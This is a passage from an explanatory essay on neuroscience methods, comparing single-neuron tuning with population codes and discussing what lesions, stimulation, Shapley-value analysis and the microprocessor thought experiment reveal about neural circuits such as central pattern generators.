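With $r_1 = 4$ and $r_2 = 2$, half the sum is 3 and half the difference is 1.

If $b$ stays fixed while $a$ varies, the first neuron's firing rises in perfect step with $a$, so even a careful experimenter could easily publish its tuning curve as that of an "$a$ cell". Vaccari and colleagues raise the possibility that some real neurons that appear selective may be mixed cells that nobody has tested enough.

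Even if the two neurons did not interact, we still could not say what the first contributes to knowledge of $a$ without mentioning the second, because that contribution depends on how some later part of the system combines their signals. The exception in the isolation claim therefore does not cover this case.

Combining neurons also makes weak preferences useful. Suppose a cell averages 10 spikes for a red bar and 10.5 for a green one, and its count typically varies by 3 from trial to trial. Researchers would not classify it as a colour cell. But if 1,000 such cells vary independently, their average total differs by 500 spikes between red and green, while the total typically varies by only about 95 from trial to trial. Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, argue that studying cells one at a time has obscured such effects.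 Earlier researchers had assigned colour and form to separate patches of V1, but later recordings showed little difference between the cells inside and outside those patches.

Variation shared between cells doesn't average away, so even a cell with no tuning can be useful. Suppose one neuron's response is $r_1 = a + n$, where $a$ is the signal and $n$ is a background fluctuation, and another's is $r_2 = n$. The second neuron's tuning curve for $a$ is flat, but subtracting its activity from the first neuron's recovers $a$ exactly. A researcher who discarded every untuned cell couldn't make this correction.

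### Mixed selectivity

In a 2013 study that gave mixed selectivity its name, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues made the strongest case that such codes matter for thought. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in monkeys that had to remember which objects they had seen and in what order. Many cells responded to combinations of the task's features in ways that looked disordered. The population of cells still carried information about every relevant feature, even after the researchers adjusted the data to remove each cell's own selectivity for that feature.

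Two hypothetical cells are enough to produce this seemingly paradoxical result. A monkey sees a cat or a dog, which it will then have to either recognise or recall. Each cell fires at 10 spikes a second in the conditions shown and is otherwise silent.

| Condition | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, recognition | 10 | 10 |
| Dog, recognition | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, recall | 0 | 10 |
| Dog, recall | 10 | 0 |

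Each cell averages 5 spikes a second in both recognition and recall, so neither is selective for the task. But comparing the two cells identifies the task, because their firing rates match in recognition and differ in recall.

Why would a brain mix signals like this? Rigotti and colleagues' answer concerns what a simple downstream cell could do with them. Consider a threshold unit like McCulloch and Pitts's, which is also called a linear classifier. Four conditions can be divided into an "on" group and an "off" group in 16 ways. Suppose the unit hears from one cell that signals the animal, $x$, and another that signals the task, $y$, each either 0 or 1. By choosing its weights and threshold, the unit can produce 14 of the 16 divisions. It can't turn on when exactly one of the inputs is on, or do the reverse. A third cell that simply adds $x$ and $y$ would not help, because the unit could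 already do that. But a cell that fires only when both are on, and so signals $xy$, makes all 16 possible. The sum

$$x + y - 2xy$$

equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Mixing therefore helps when it is nonlinear, so that a cell's response to a combination is not just the sum of its responses to the parts.

More cells of this kind raise the dimensionality of the population's activity, meaning the number of independent directions in which it varies. Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality by counting how many linear classifiers they could train that also worked on data held back from training, as Ebitz and Hayden (2021) explain in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*. More classifiers worked on trials the monkeys got right than on trials they got wrong, which suggests that dimensionality fell when the monkeys made mistakes.

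This does not show that the monkeys needed the extra dimensions. Ebitz and Hayden point out that a classifier can also fail because the neurons' responses are noisier. Some errors happen when an animal is exploring its options, which increases noise, and other studies have found that dimensionality rises during exploration. The evidence for what a simple reader could extract from mixed cells is stronger than the evidence that a drop in dimensionality caused the errors.

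Researchers have since found mixed responses widely. Vaccari and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats judged the rate of flashes, clicks or both and then chose one of two ports. Neurons in the rats' parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, rarely signalled only the choice or only the type of stimulus, but a linear classifier could easily read both from the population. In monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots, single parietal neurons mixed relevant and irrelevant information, and the gradual build-up of evidence was visible only in the population.

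### The population doctrine

Results like these led some neuroscientists to propose a successor to the neuron doctrine. In *Towards the neural population doctrine*, Saxena and Cunningham (2019) see the field moving towards treating populations as the "essential unit" of computation. Ebitz and Hayden define the population doctrine as the belief that "the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation".

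Researchers who adopt the doctrine plot the activity of the whole population at one moment as a single point in a space with one axis for each neuron. The point moves as activity changes. A direction along which it moves when some feature of the task changes is a coding dimension for that feature. In the two-neuron example, both rates rise together when $a$ increases, so the point moves diagonally. When $b$ increases, the first neuron's rate rises and the second's falls. Both neurons' rates change in each case, so neither coding dimension lies along a single neuron's axis.

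Thinking this way can suggest measurements that someone studying one cell at a time would be unlikely to make. In the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, which helps to identify objects, the direction of the population's activity from zero indicates which object the animal is looking at. Ebitz and Hayden report that Jaegle and colleagues also examined the activity's distance from zero, which depends on the total firing of all the cells, whatever they are tuned to. That distance predicted how well the animal would later remember the object.

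As worded, though, the doctrine is stronger than this evidence supports. A population may be the right unit for describing what information is available, but every spike in it still comes from a single cell combining the inputs on its own dendrites, and the mixing may happen there. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* (2025) reports simulations in which random wiring and strongly nonlinear dendrites make cells selective for combinations of three or four inputs. If real cells work this way, explaining the population's most useful property will require the biophysics of its individual cells.

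### What single cells still reveal

Populations are also less uniform than a thoroughly mixed code would be. Vaccari and colleagues describe recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the left or right hand or shoulder. Different groups of cells represented different body parts. Within each group, information about the side of the body and whether the movement was imagined or attempted was mixed at random. The researchers called this "partially mixed selectivity".

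The prefrontal cortex seems to contain both kinds of cell too. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), monkeys decided whether two numbers were the same. Some neurons responded only to number, only to the order of the numbers or only to the decision, while others responded to combinations of these. Across the population, the decision was encoded in a few dimensions that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen, and the same readout worked for new pairs of numbers. So although a high-dimensional code lets a readout pick out arbitrary combinations, a simple code is better for treating different cases alike.

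Pooling activity can hide such specialised cells. If half the cells in a group raise their rate by 10 and half lower it by 10, the group's average does not change. Population methods avoid this by giving each neuron its own axis, but researchers usually then keep only the directions in which activity varies most. If 990 of 1,000 neurons rise and fall together with the animal's arousal, and the other 10 vary just as strongly with its decision, arousal accounts for 99 per cent of the variation. A summary that kept only the largest dimension would then omit the decision entirely.

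A subtler problem remains even when researchers keep every dimension. Compare the mixed pair, $r_1 = a + b$ and $r_2 = a - b$, with a specialised pair, $r_1 = \sqrt{2}\,a$ and $r_2 = \sqrt{2}\,b$. If $a$ changes by $\Delta a$ and $b$ by $\Delta b$, the squared distance that the point moves is the same for both pairs:

$$(\Delta a + \Delta b)^2 + (\Delta a - \Delta b)^2 = 2(\Delta a)^2 + 2(\Delta b)^2$$

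The two populations have identical geometry, since one is a rotated (and reflected) copy of the other. But silencing a cell in the specialised pair removes only one quantity, whereas silencing a cell in the mixed pair makes both uncertain. Distances alone cannot distinguish the two pairs, but recording from a single cell while varying $a$ and $b$ separately can. Whittington and Dorrell's defence of single neurons is also persuasive here, because the limits on energy and firing rates that they cite favour some of these arrangements over others.

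A cell's tuning can also change with what the animal is doing. According to Vaccari and colleagues, some parietal and prefrontal neurons respond differently to a stimulus's location depending on whether the animal must remember that stimulus or compare it with a remembered one. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) reports similar flexibility across tasks. An accurate tuning curve from one task may therefore not predict the cell's responses well in another.

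### Information present and information used

Both approaches start by asking what an observer could learn from neural activity. An observer with a computer can combine the activity of any recorded neurons in any way, but the brain can only use combinations that its own wiring makes. Ebitz and Hayden note, for example, that researchers can decode how much an animal values an option from activity in many brain regions. Those regions may represent value so that other regions can act on it, or the signal may equally be a by-product of whatever computation produces the choice. They warn that finding a representation doesn't show what the activity is for, and this applies to populations as much as to single cells.

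Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, argues that a pattern works as a representation only if something receives it. A neon sign may stand for a popular drink, but it doesn't increase sales unless someone sees it. Edwards imagines a bank of a million visual cells, of which 73,456 are firing. Perhaps 6,228 cells send branches to each cell in one region and 18,992 send them to another. A researcher might decode the complete pattern, but no cell receives all of it. Each receiving cell gets its own selection of signals, and silent cells can matter to the message as much as firing ones. Edwards concludes that individual cells still have specific roles, because signals come together on the dendrites of particular cells.

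The receiver can even determine whether a neuron counts as mixed. Suppose the two neurons with $r_1 = a + b$ and $r_2 = a - b$ drive the left and right wheels of a small cart, where $a$ is its forward speed and $b$ sets how sharply it turns right. Both neurons look mixed to someone who thinks in terms of speed and turning, but someone who traces their signals will find one neuron for each wheel. An observer could calculate the forward speed as half the sum of $r_1$ and $r_2$, but no part of the cart has to do so. Vaccari and colleagues notice the same difficulty in real data. A cell that signals position counts as selective even though position has two coordinates, while a cell that signals position and context counts as mixed.

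Selectivity can still rule out some roles. If the joint activity of a group of neurons doesn't vary with an object's colour, then no downstream cell can get information about the colour from that group. The same inference fails for a single untuned cell, because downstream cells may use its activity to remove noise from another cell's signal. Selectivity is weaker evidence that a neuron does have a particular role. A neuron that fires for rightward motion may signal that motion to another part of the brain, but to establish that it does, a researcher needs to know where its axon goes and what the cells it reaches do with the signal, as with the retina's direction-selective ganglion cells.

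Researchers can get better evidence of use than tuning alone provides by checking whether small, accidental variations in neural activity predict what an animal does. In one study that Ebitz and Hayden describe, the position of a population's activity along a coding dimension for attention predicted, on individual trials, whether the animal would detect a subtle change. But shared noise can mislead researchers here too. Suppose two neighbouring neurons both have activity $a + n$, but the animal's choice depends only on the first. Their tuning curves are identical, and both predict the choice equally well. An experimenter could tell them apart by silencing each one in turn.

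## What removing or stimulating a neuron shows about its role

If an animal stops doing something when an experimenter silences a neuron, then the neuron made a difference to that behaviour. Paul Broca's claim about speech rested on this kind of evidence, since his patient had lost the ability to speak and had damage at the front of the brain. The reasoning has two steps:

1. The behaviour fails without neuron X, so X makes a difference to the behaviour.
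2. X makes a difference to the behaviour, so X performs it.

Removing or stimulating a neuron gives fairly safe evidence of its causal contribution, at least under the conditions of the experiment, but much weaker evidence of its role. For example, unplugging a computer stops it from adding numbers, even though the plug doesn't do the addition.

Experimenters usually stimulate the neuron as well, to strengthen the inference. By the standard criteria Parker describes, a neuron is necessary for an effect if it is active when the effect occurs and silencing it makes the effect disappear. It is sufficient if activating it produces the effect. A neuron can meet both criteria and still depend on other neurons to produce the effect. In one of Parker's examples, a neuron excites three others, and an output neuron fires only when it receives the combined input of all four. Activating the first neuron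 makes the output neuron fire and silencing it stops the firing, but the first neuron's signal alone would not be enough.

### Gregory's radio

The psychologist Richard Gregory raised an early objection to the second step at a meeting at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which he retells in an interview for Web of Stories. If you take a part out of a radio, the radio may howl, but that doesn't mean the part was a howl suppressor. Gregory thinks many neurologists make this mistake when a symptom follows the loss of some part of the brain. They are observing a different system, in which each remaining part works in changed surroundings.

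Suppose the missing part is a capacitor that keeps the supply voltage steady for all the radio's amplifiers. Without it, a strong signal at the output makes the voltage dip. The dip disturbs the first amplifier, the later ones magnify the disturbance, and the radio begins to oscillate, producing a howl. But a designer could also have fitted a different part purely to prevent oscillation, and removing that part would produce much the same howl, so we can't tell from the howl alone which kind of part is missing.

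Gregory thought it broadly correct that different regions of the brain do different things, but he objected to inferring what each region does from the symptoms of its loss. He thought recordings and brain scans raised the same problem.

Neurologists use the word diaschisis for the widespread changes that can follow damage to one place. Parker shows how these changes can also hide an effect. In another of his circuits, an inhibitory neuron acts on two output neurons, and the second output neuron inhibits the first. Suppose that silencing the inhibitory neuron would directly let the first output neuron fire 10 more spikes a second. Silencing it also makes the second output neuron fire faster, and the extra inhibition from that neuron could remove those 10 spikes. An experimenter who measured only the first output neuron would then see no change and might conclude that the inhibitory neuron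 has no influence on it, when it actually has two influences that cancel each other.

### When either neuron is enough and when it takes both

Even without feedback or cancellation, removing neurons one at a time can mislead. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each send an axon to the same muscle. In one animal the muscle contracts if either neuron fires, and in another only if both fire. Each animal scores 1 if it moves and 0 if it does not.

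| | Both working | A silenced | B silenced | Both silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It takes both neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who silenced each neuron in turn would conclude that neither matters in the first animal. In the second, each neuron would seem responsible for the whole movement. However, activating A in a resting animal moves the first animal but not the second. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary for movement in the first animal, and necessary but not sufficient in the second.

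The two neurons never act on each other in either animal, yet the effect of removing A depends on B. The isolation claim therefore fails for causal contribution even when the neurons don't interact. A nervous system can also produce the first case by adapting after it loses a neuron, and language models sometimes compensate for a missing component too.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way of dividing credit that considers every combination of parts. Imagine building the system by adding its neurons one at a time. The improvement when neuron $i$ joins depends on which neurons are already there, so the Shapley value averages that improvement over every possible order:

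$$\gamma_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $R$ runs through all $n!$ orders of the neurons, $S_i(R)$ is the set of neurons that come before $i$ in $R$, and $v(S)$ is the system's performance when only the neurons in $S$ are working.

Two neurons can join in only two orders. If either neuron is enough, A adds 1 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its value is $(1+0)/2 = 1/2$. If both are needed, A adds nothing when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, so its value is $(0+1)/2 = 1/2$. The same calculation gives B a value of one half in both animals.

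The Shapley values match because they add up to the intact system's performance when a system with no working parts scores zero, and because interchangeable parts always receive equal values. Any two interchangeable neurons that together produce a score of 1 must therefore get one half each. The same would be true in a third animal in which each neuron independently supplied half of the movement. Silencing A would leave the first animal's movement intact, abolish the second's and halve the third's, but A's Shapley value is the same in all three.

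A second number can recover what the average conceals. For two neurons, it is the performance of the pair minus the performance of each neuron alone:

$$I_{AB}=v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})$$

This is $-1$ when either neuron alone is enough, $+1$ when both are needed, and 0 when their contributions simply add. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, use a version of this measure for larger networks. They call a positive result net synergy and a negative one net redundancy.

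The Shapley value also leaves out time. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* explains the value using an orchestra. One string player has a small value because the others cover for a missing colleague, but the string section as a whole has a large one. Neither value measures when in the piece the strings mattered.

### Shapley values in worms and a game-playing network

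Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, had already questioned whether removing parts one at a time was adequate even for simple neuronal systems. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, presented a method for calculating Shapley values from experiments that disable several parts at once. They tried it on a model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and on data from experiments in which cooling temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains.

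Testing every combination of neurons would take many experiments. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, studied eight pairs of sensory neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which allow $2^8 = 256$ combinations of working and missing pairs. Earlier experimenters had killed neurons with a laser and tested how well the worms moved towards various attractive chemicals, but their data covered only 31 combinations. Kaufman and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the rest. On results held back from the model, its predictions explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variation, depending on the chemical.

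One pair of neurons, ASE, contributed most to finding all four chemicals reported. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, which means that on average worms would find the chemicals more successfully without it. Other experiments have shown that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances. A neuron can thus contribute negatively to one capacity because it is useful for another, and the value does not identify the other capacity. The problem of missing combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to 150 areas of the human brain, which have more than $10^{45}$ possible combinations of damage.

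Fakhar and Hilgetag could test far more combinations because their network was artificial. They used an algorithm that imitates evolution to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They then silenced the neurons and connections, first one at a time and then in about 70,000 combinations.

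Removing one element at a time gave a puzzling result for neuron 0, an output neuron with an inhibitory connection to itself. Cutting that connection did more damage than cutting any other, but silencing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, barely affected the score. When Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated Shapley values, neuron 0 ranked as the most influential neuron in the network.

The wiring explains the puzzle because one of the network's inputs strongly excites neuron 0, which represents the choice to do nothing. Normally its inhibitory loop suppresses neuron 0, which lets the player move and shoot. Without the loop, neuron 0 wins the competition among the outputs and the player freezes. If the experimenter also cuts the excitatory input, the network plays well again. Neurologists call this the Sprague effect, in which a second injury reverses the impairment caused by a first.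 Researchers first described it in cats and later found it in people.

A simplified calculation shows how the Shapley value treats the two connections. Let the score be 1 if the network plays properly and 0 if it freezes, with everything else intact. The network freezes only when it has the exciting input without the loop. The loop adds 0 to the score if it is added first and 1 if it is added after the input, so its Shapley value is the average, one half. The input lowers the score by 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added after the loop, so its value is minus one half. Fakhar and Hilgetag's measured values have the same signs. The loop matters only because it cancels a harmful input, and as they note, evolution could have removed the input instead.

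In this network, unlike in Gregory's radio, the missing part really was a suppressor. But Fakhar and Hilgetag established this by examining the wiring and the activity, after using the Shapley values to decide where to look. They say that the value measures how much an element contributes but doesn't show what it computes. A high value also doesn't mean that the intact network would work much worse without the neuron. The value averages a neuron's contribution over random orders of adding neurons, and on average half of the others are still missing when it joins, so the value largely describes badly damaged networks. Silencing neuron 0 alone correctly showed that the intact network loses very little without it.

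### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I computer used this chip, and the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console used it or a nearly identical one. The Visual6502 team had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches), which let a simulator reproduce the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

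The chip's "behaviours" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games failed | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two games failed | 200 | 6% |
| One game failed | 186 | 5% |
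| No game failed | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

By the usual reasoning, some of the 186 would be Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any program can use. Removing a transistor might stop only one game because no other game needs a certain operation before its first frame. The 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect may still be used later in the games, since the test covered only the start of each one.

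They disabled each transistor by fixing it in the on position, which can send false signals to parts that might have worked without it. This is closer to stimulating a neuron constantly than to removing it, so a failure doesn't strictly show that the chip needed that transistor.

Jonas and Kording also measured how transistors were tuned to brightness. They treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared a transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and some had tuning curves with a single smooth peak, much like those of visual neurons. But none of the five they present as examples was directly related to the pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed between stages of the game.

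Other methods had some success. One reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Another method tested whether past activity in one region predicted activity in another. It correctly found that the chip's registers, which are small stores for numbers, influence its accumulator, where results collect, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

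None of this produced the explanation an engineering student learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, uses the result to route numbers between registers and the circuits that add them, and then repeats the cycle. That explanation hardly mentions individual transistors. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not have led to it, and that neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking". They think they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, or if they had known that processors contain adders and had looked for one.

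### Is a brain too unlike a chip?

An obvious objection is that brains are not built like processors, and Jonas and Kording accept many of the differences. Neurons are much slower than transistors but work in parallel on a far greater scale, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The brain evolved over a very long time, while a small team designed the chip in a few years.

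Probably the biggest weakness in the comparison is that a processor runs whatever program it is given. The 6502 went on sale years before anyone wrote Donkey Kong, so no part of it could have been specialised for that game. A brain, by contrast, stores much of what it learns in the connections between its neurons, so a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston could be a specialised part.

Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can observe and alter every part of it. This is a good reply for methods that look for general organisation, but it is less convincing for removals, because they work best on specialised parts, which a general-purpose chip lacks.

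Evidence from neural networks is a better reply. Nobody designed Fakhar and Hilgetag's network by hand, and everything it had learned lay in its own structure, yet removing single neurons gave a confusing picture of 19 neurons. In a trial of the *Neural system prediction and identification challenge*, 20 mathematicians, engineers, physicists and biologists received the complete connections and activity of small neural networks, and tools for probing them. Almost nobody could work out what any of the networks did. One participant came close with a seven-neuron network by studying its connections before its activity, but the same strategy failed on the other networks. In another case, someone identified a function the designers had not deliberately built in.

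The difficulty also arises outside processors, but not in every case. When researchers destroyed the starburst cells of the retina, they learned something about how animals detect motion, because they were testing a specific capacity and could relate the result to what they knew about the retina's wiring. The participants in the challenge had the wiring but did not know which capacity to explain.

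### Stimulating a single cell

Stimulating a neuron shows what it can cause, and in the cortex a single neuron can have large effects. Luccioli, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2014), in *Clique of Functional Hubs Orchestrates Population Bursts in Developmentally Regulated Neural Networks*, review experiments in which stimulating one pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex, moved a whisker, affected an animal's perception or changed its brain state. They also report that one extra spike in a living cortex can produce a few dozen extra spikes in the neurons that receive it.

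If each of those spikes produced another 30, there would be 900 at the next step and 27,000 at the one after. Activity in the cortex doesn't normally grow like this, so something must limit the spread, and inhibition is a likely candidate. Luccioli and colleagues describe another experiment in which a burst of spikes in one pyramidal cell activated a large share of the nearby inhibitory cells of one type, but only a few excitatory cells.

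These results show that a single cortical cell can sometimes affect behaviour, but not that animals normally rely on single cells. Suppose a trained rat reports a touch on 20 per cent of trials without stimulation and on 25 per cent when an experimenter stimulates one neuron (invented figures). The experimenter might need about a thousand trials to be confident of the difference. The effect would be remarkable for a single cell, but the rat would still miss the stimulation on most trials, and removing the cell might not measurably change how well it detects real touches.

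Whether a neuron can move a whisker also depends on everything between the neuron and the muscle. Sreenivasan, Esmaeili and colleagues (2016), in *Movement Initiation Signals in Mouse Whisker Motor Cortex*, used light to stimulate or inactivate a whole region of the mouse's motor cortex. Stimulating the region made the mouse sweep its whiskers back and forth, and inactivating it suppressed the start of such movements. These results support the idea that the region helps start the movements, but they don't show whether any particular cell in it is necessary, because the region could work like the animal in which either neuron was enough.

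Removing a neuron can have the same effect as stimulating it, which can make the results appear contradictory. Luccioli and colleagues simulated a young network of excitatory neurons that fires in occasional collective bursts. Four of the neurons set off each burst by firing in a precise sequence. Deleting any one of the four broke the sequence and stopped the bursts. Stimulating any one of three of them also stopped the bursts, because forcing a neuron to fire rapidly disrupted the sequence's timing. Without knowing about the sequence, one might infer from the deletions that these neurons promote bursts and from the stimulation that they suppress them.

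These four neurons had relatively few connections, so a researcher looking for the best-connected cells would have overlooked them. Any one of them could silence the simulated network only because, as in a developing brain, its more excitable neurons had fewer connections and its neurons with many inputs also had many outputs. In a network without these patterns, deleting a single neuron never changed the rate of bursts by more than about 15 per cent, and stimulating one had even less effect.

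### From an effect to a role

Parker gives the criteria that neurobiologists have long used for explaining a behaviour by a circuit. They must identify the neurons involved, establish the direct synaptic connections between them, measure the properties of the cells and synapses, and then combine these findings into a single explanation of the behaviour. Removing or stimulating a neuron helps mainly with identifying the neurons involved, and even then it can lead researchers to include or exclude a neuron wrongly.

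If stimulating a cell moves a whisker, a researcher who wants to claim that the cell's role is to help start whisker movements would first need to know whether it fires before natural movements, at rates like those used in the stimulation. Silencing it together with similar cells would help to show whether other cells compensate when it alone is silenced. The researcher would then need to trace the path from the cell to the muscles and check that the signals along it are strong and fast enough to explain the movement. Without evidence of such a path, the cell could be like the capacitor in the radio, which affects the output but has a different role.

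Inferring a neuron's role from its removal can be circular. *Dynamic systems approaches and levels of analysis in the nervous system* points out that interpreting the removal of a component already requires assumptions about the system, and researchers then use the result to support those assumptions. One way to avoid this is to use an account of the system to predict the effect of an intervention that played no part in building it. Researchers ran this kind of test when they silenced the border cells in the rat's barrel cortex.

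Another good example that Fakhar and Hilgetag describe is a study by Inagaki and colleagues of mice that had to remember, through a delay, which response to make. Activity in part of the motor cortex persisted during the delay. When the researchers briefly disturbed this activity, it usually recovered, but sometimes it switched to a different stable pattern and the mouse made the wrong choice. Together with a computational model, these results were evidence about how the activity holds a decision, as well as which tissue the memory depends on.

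Meeting all of Parker's criteria is hard even in small nervous systems. Researchers often infer connections by indirect methods, so they can mistake an indirect link for a direct one. They also group neurons into populations and average their values, which can erase differences that matter. Parker, who works on the lamprey's spinal cord, says that the standard account of its swimming circuit relies on assumptions and extrapolations where evidence is missing. Shapley values calculated from a model of that circuit, like those of Keinan and colleagues, depend on the model's assumptions.

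## Circuits in which every neuron is known

Gaps in the evidence could explain what remains puzzling about the lamprey's swimming. In a few smaller circuits, researchers have closed most such gaps. One of these circuits controls breathing in the pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis*, which breathes by opening and closing a hole that leads to its lung. Studies of the intact nervous system suggested that some combination of three neurons produced the breathing rhythm, but researchers didn't know which of the three were necessary or whether other neurons were needed too.

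In 1990 Syed, Bulloch and Lukowiak took the three neurons out of the snail and grew them in a dish. The cells put out new fibres within about a day and formed synapses like those in the animal. Dattani (2008), in *Modeling of neuron-semiconductor interactions in neuronal networks interfaced with silicon chips*, recounts that no single neuron or pair produced the rhythm, but all three together did.

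The rhythm is emergent in Chang's sense, because none of the neurons shows it in isolation. But the circuit also looks like one of Levins's composed systems, such as an electronic oscillator, because the neurons kept their own electrical properties when isolated in the dish. A researcher could therefore learn each neuron's input-output rule by studying it separately, but not its role in timing the snail's breathing. The experiment established which neurons are enough for the rhythm but did not explain how they produce it, since the cells can generate it without anyone understanding the mechanism.

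The dish also left out all but one of the several roles these neurons have in the animal. According to *Respiratory behavior in the pond snail Lynmaea stagnalis*, two of the three also inhibit the networks that make the snail move about and withdraw its body. Touching the breathing hole as it opens makes it close and inhibits one of the neurons in the middle of its burst.

### Rhythms from single cells and rhythms from circuits

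The snail's three neurons form a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a repeated pattern of movement without needing timing signals from the senses. Such circuits control breathing, walking, swimming and chewing. *Invertebrate Central Pattern Generation Moves along*, a 2005 review by Marder, Bucher and colleagues, describes two sources of rhythm. Some neurons fire in rhythmic bursts by themselves. Others fire steadily or stay silent when alone, and the rhythm comes from their interaction. For example, two neurons that inhibit each other can take turns firing.

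The circuit that drives the leech's heartbeat was a standard example of neurons firing in turn. When researchers blocked the synapses with drugs and recorded from inside the cells, each neuron fired steadily, so the bursts seemed to come from the interaction between neurons. But when researchers later recorded from outside the cells, most of the isolated neurons burst. The earlier electrodes had pierced the membrane and let a little current leak, which was enough to stop the bursts. When researchers cancelled part of the leak electronically, the bursts returned.

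The network had looked indispensable in the original experiments because the method of isolating the neuron changed how it behaved. The network still matters, though. In computer models, a lone heart neuron bursts only within a very narrow range of settings, while a connected pair bursts over a much wider range and tolerates a realistic leak. Interactions therefore make the rhythm reliable when the cell is healthy, and they generate the rhythm when the cell is slightly damaged. A tiny change in the cell can thus determine whether interactions dominate.

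### Fourteen neurons with a complete wiring diagram

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of 30 neurons that moves the foregut of lobsters and crabs. Fourteen of them, of six types, form the pyloric circuit, which controls pumping and filtering at the back of the foregut. Harris-Warrick, in *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks*, described it around 1990 as the best understood of all neural circuits. Biologists could recognise each neuron in one animal after another, and they had mapped every connection. The chemical synapses in the circuit are all inhibitory, and the electrical synapses pass current directly between neurons.

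The basic cycle has four steps:

1. Three electrically coupled neurons fire a burst together. They are the anterior burster (AB) and two pyloric dilators (PD), and their burst widens the gut.
2. The burst inhibits the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and the pyloric (PY) neurons, which fall silent.
3. When the burst ends, the LP neuron rebounds from the inhibition and fires, and then the PY neurons do. Their activity narrows the gut.
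4. The first three neurons burst again, and the cycle repeats.

The wiring diagram alone does not predict this cycle, because it does not show that the AB neuron can burst or that the LP neuron fires when inhibition stops. Harris-Warrick reports that early models built from simple threshold units explained some of the firing order but not the whole pattern. The models became fairly good for one set of conditions once they included how each neuron responds to its inputs. He still described "how it works" as an open topic of research.

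The LP neuron inhibits the PD neurons in return. Marder and colleagues explain that this inhibition can make the next burst earlier or later, depending on when in the cycle it arrives. So, unlike in the two-neuron loop, knowing that the feedback is inhibitory isn't enough to predict the direction of an isolated model's error.

Another puzzle was how the neurons keep roughly the same position in the cycle over a wide range of speeds. If the LP neuron starts firing 0.8 seconds into a 1.5-second cycle, it starts just over halfway through. With the same delay in a 2-second cycle, it would start only 40 per cent of the way through. Marder and colleagues describe an explanation that combines two properties. The synapses weaken when bursts come quickly and recover when they come slowly, and a potassium current in the receiving neuron delays its firing for longer after stronger inhibition. In a simple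 model, the current alone did not keep the neuron's position steady as the cycle slowed. The weakening synapses alone were much less effective than the two together, so studying only the neuron or only the synapse would have led someone to underestimate the contribution of both.

### Selverston's doubts

Allen Selverston, whose group did much of the work of mapping the pyloric circuit, had already asked whether this kind of research could succeed. Selverston (1980), in *Are central pattern generators understandable?*, thought it unlikely that the techniques of the time would ever lead to a complete understanding of any but the simplest pattern generators. He gave three main reasons:

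- Researchers could not identify and characterise all the neurons in a circuit.
- They described the parts in detail but had no theory for analysing how the parts worked together, beyond models that imitate the behaviour.
- Their data were rarely good enough to test a specific model, so they produced ad hoc explanations that usually turned out to be wrong.

He blamed the failures of modelling mainly on the data. His remedy was to characterise every neuron, map the connections, and then use the map to analyse how the synapses interact.

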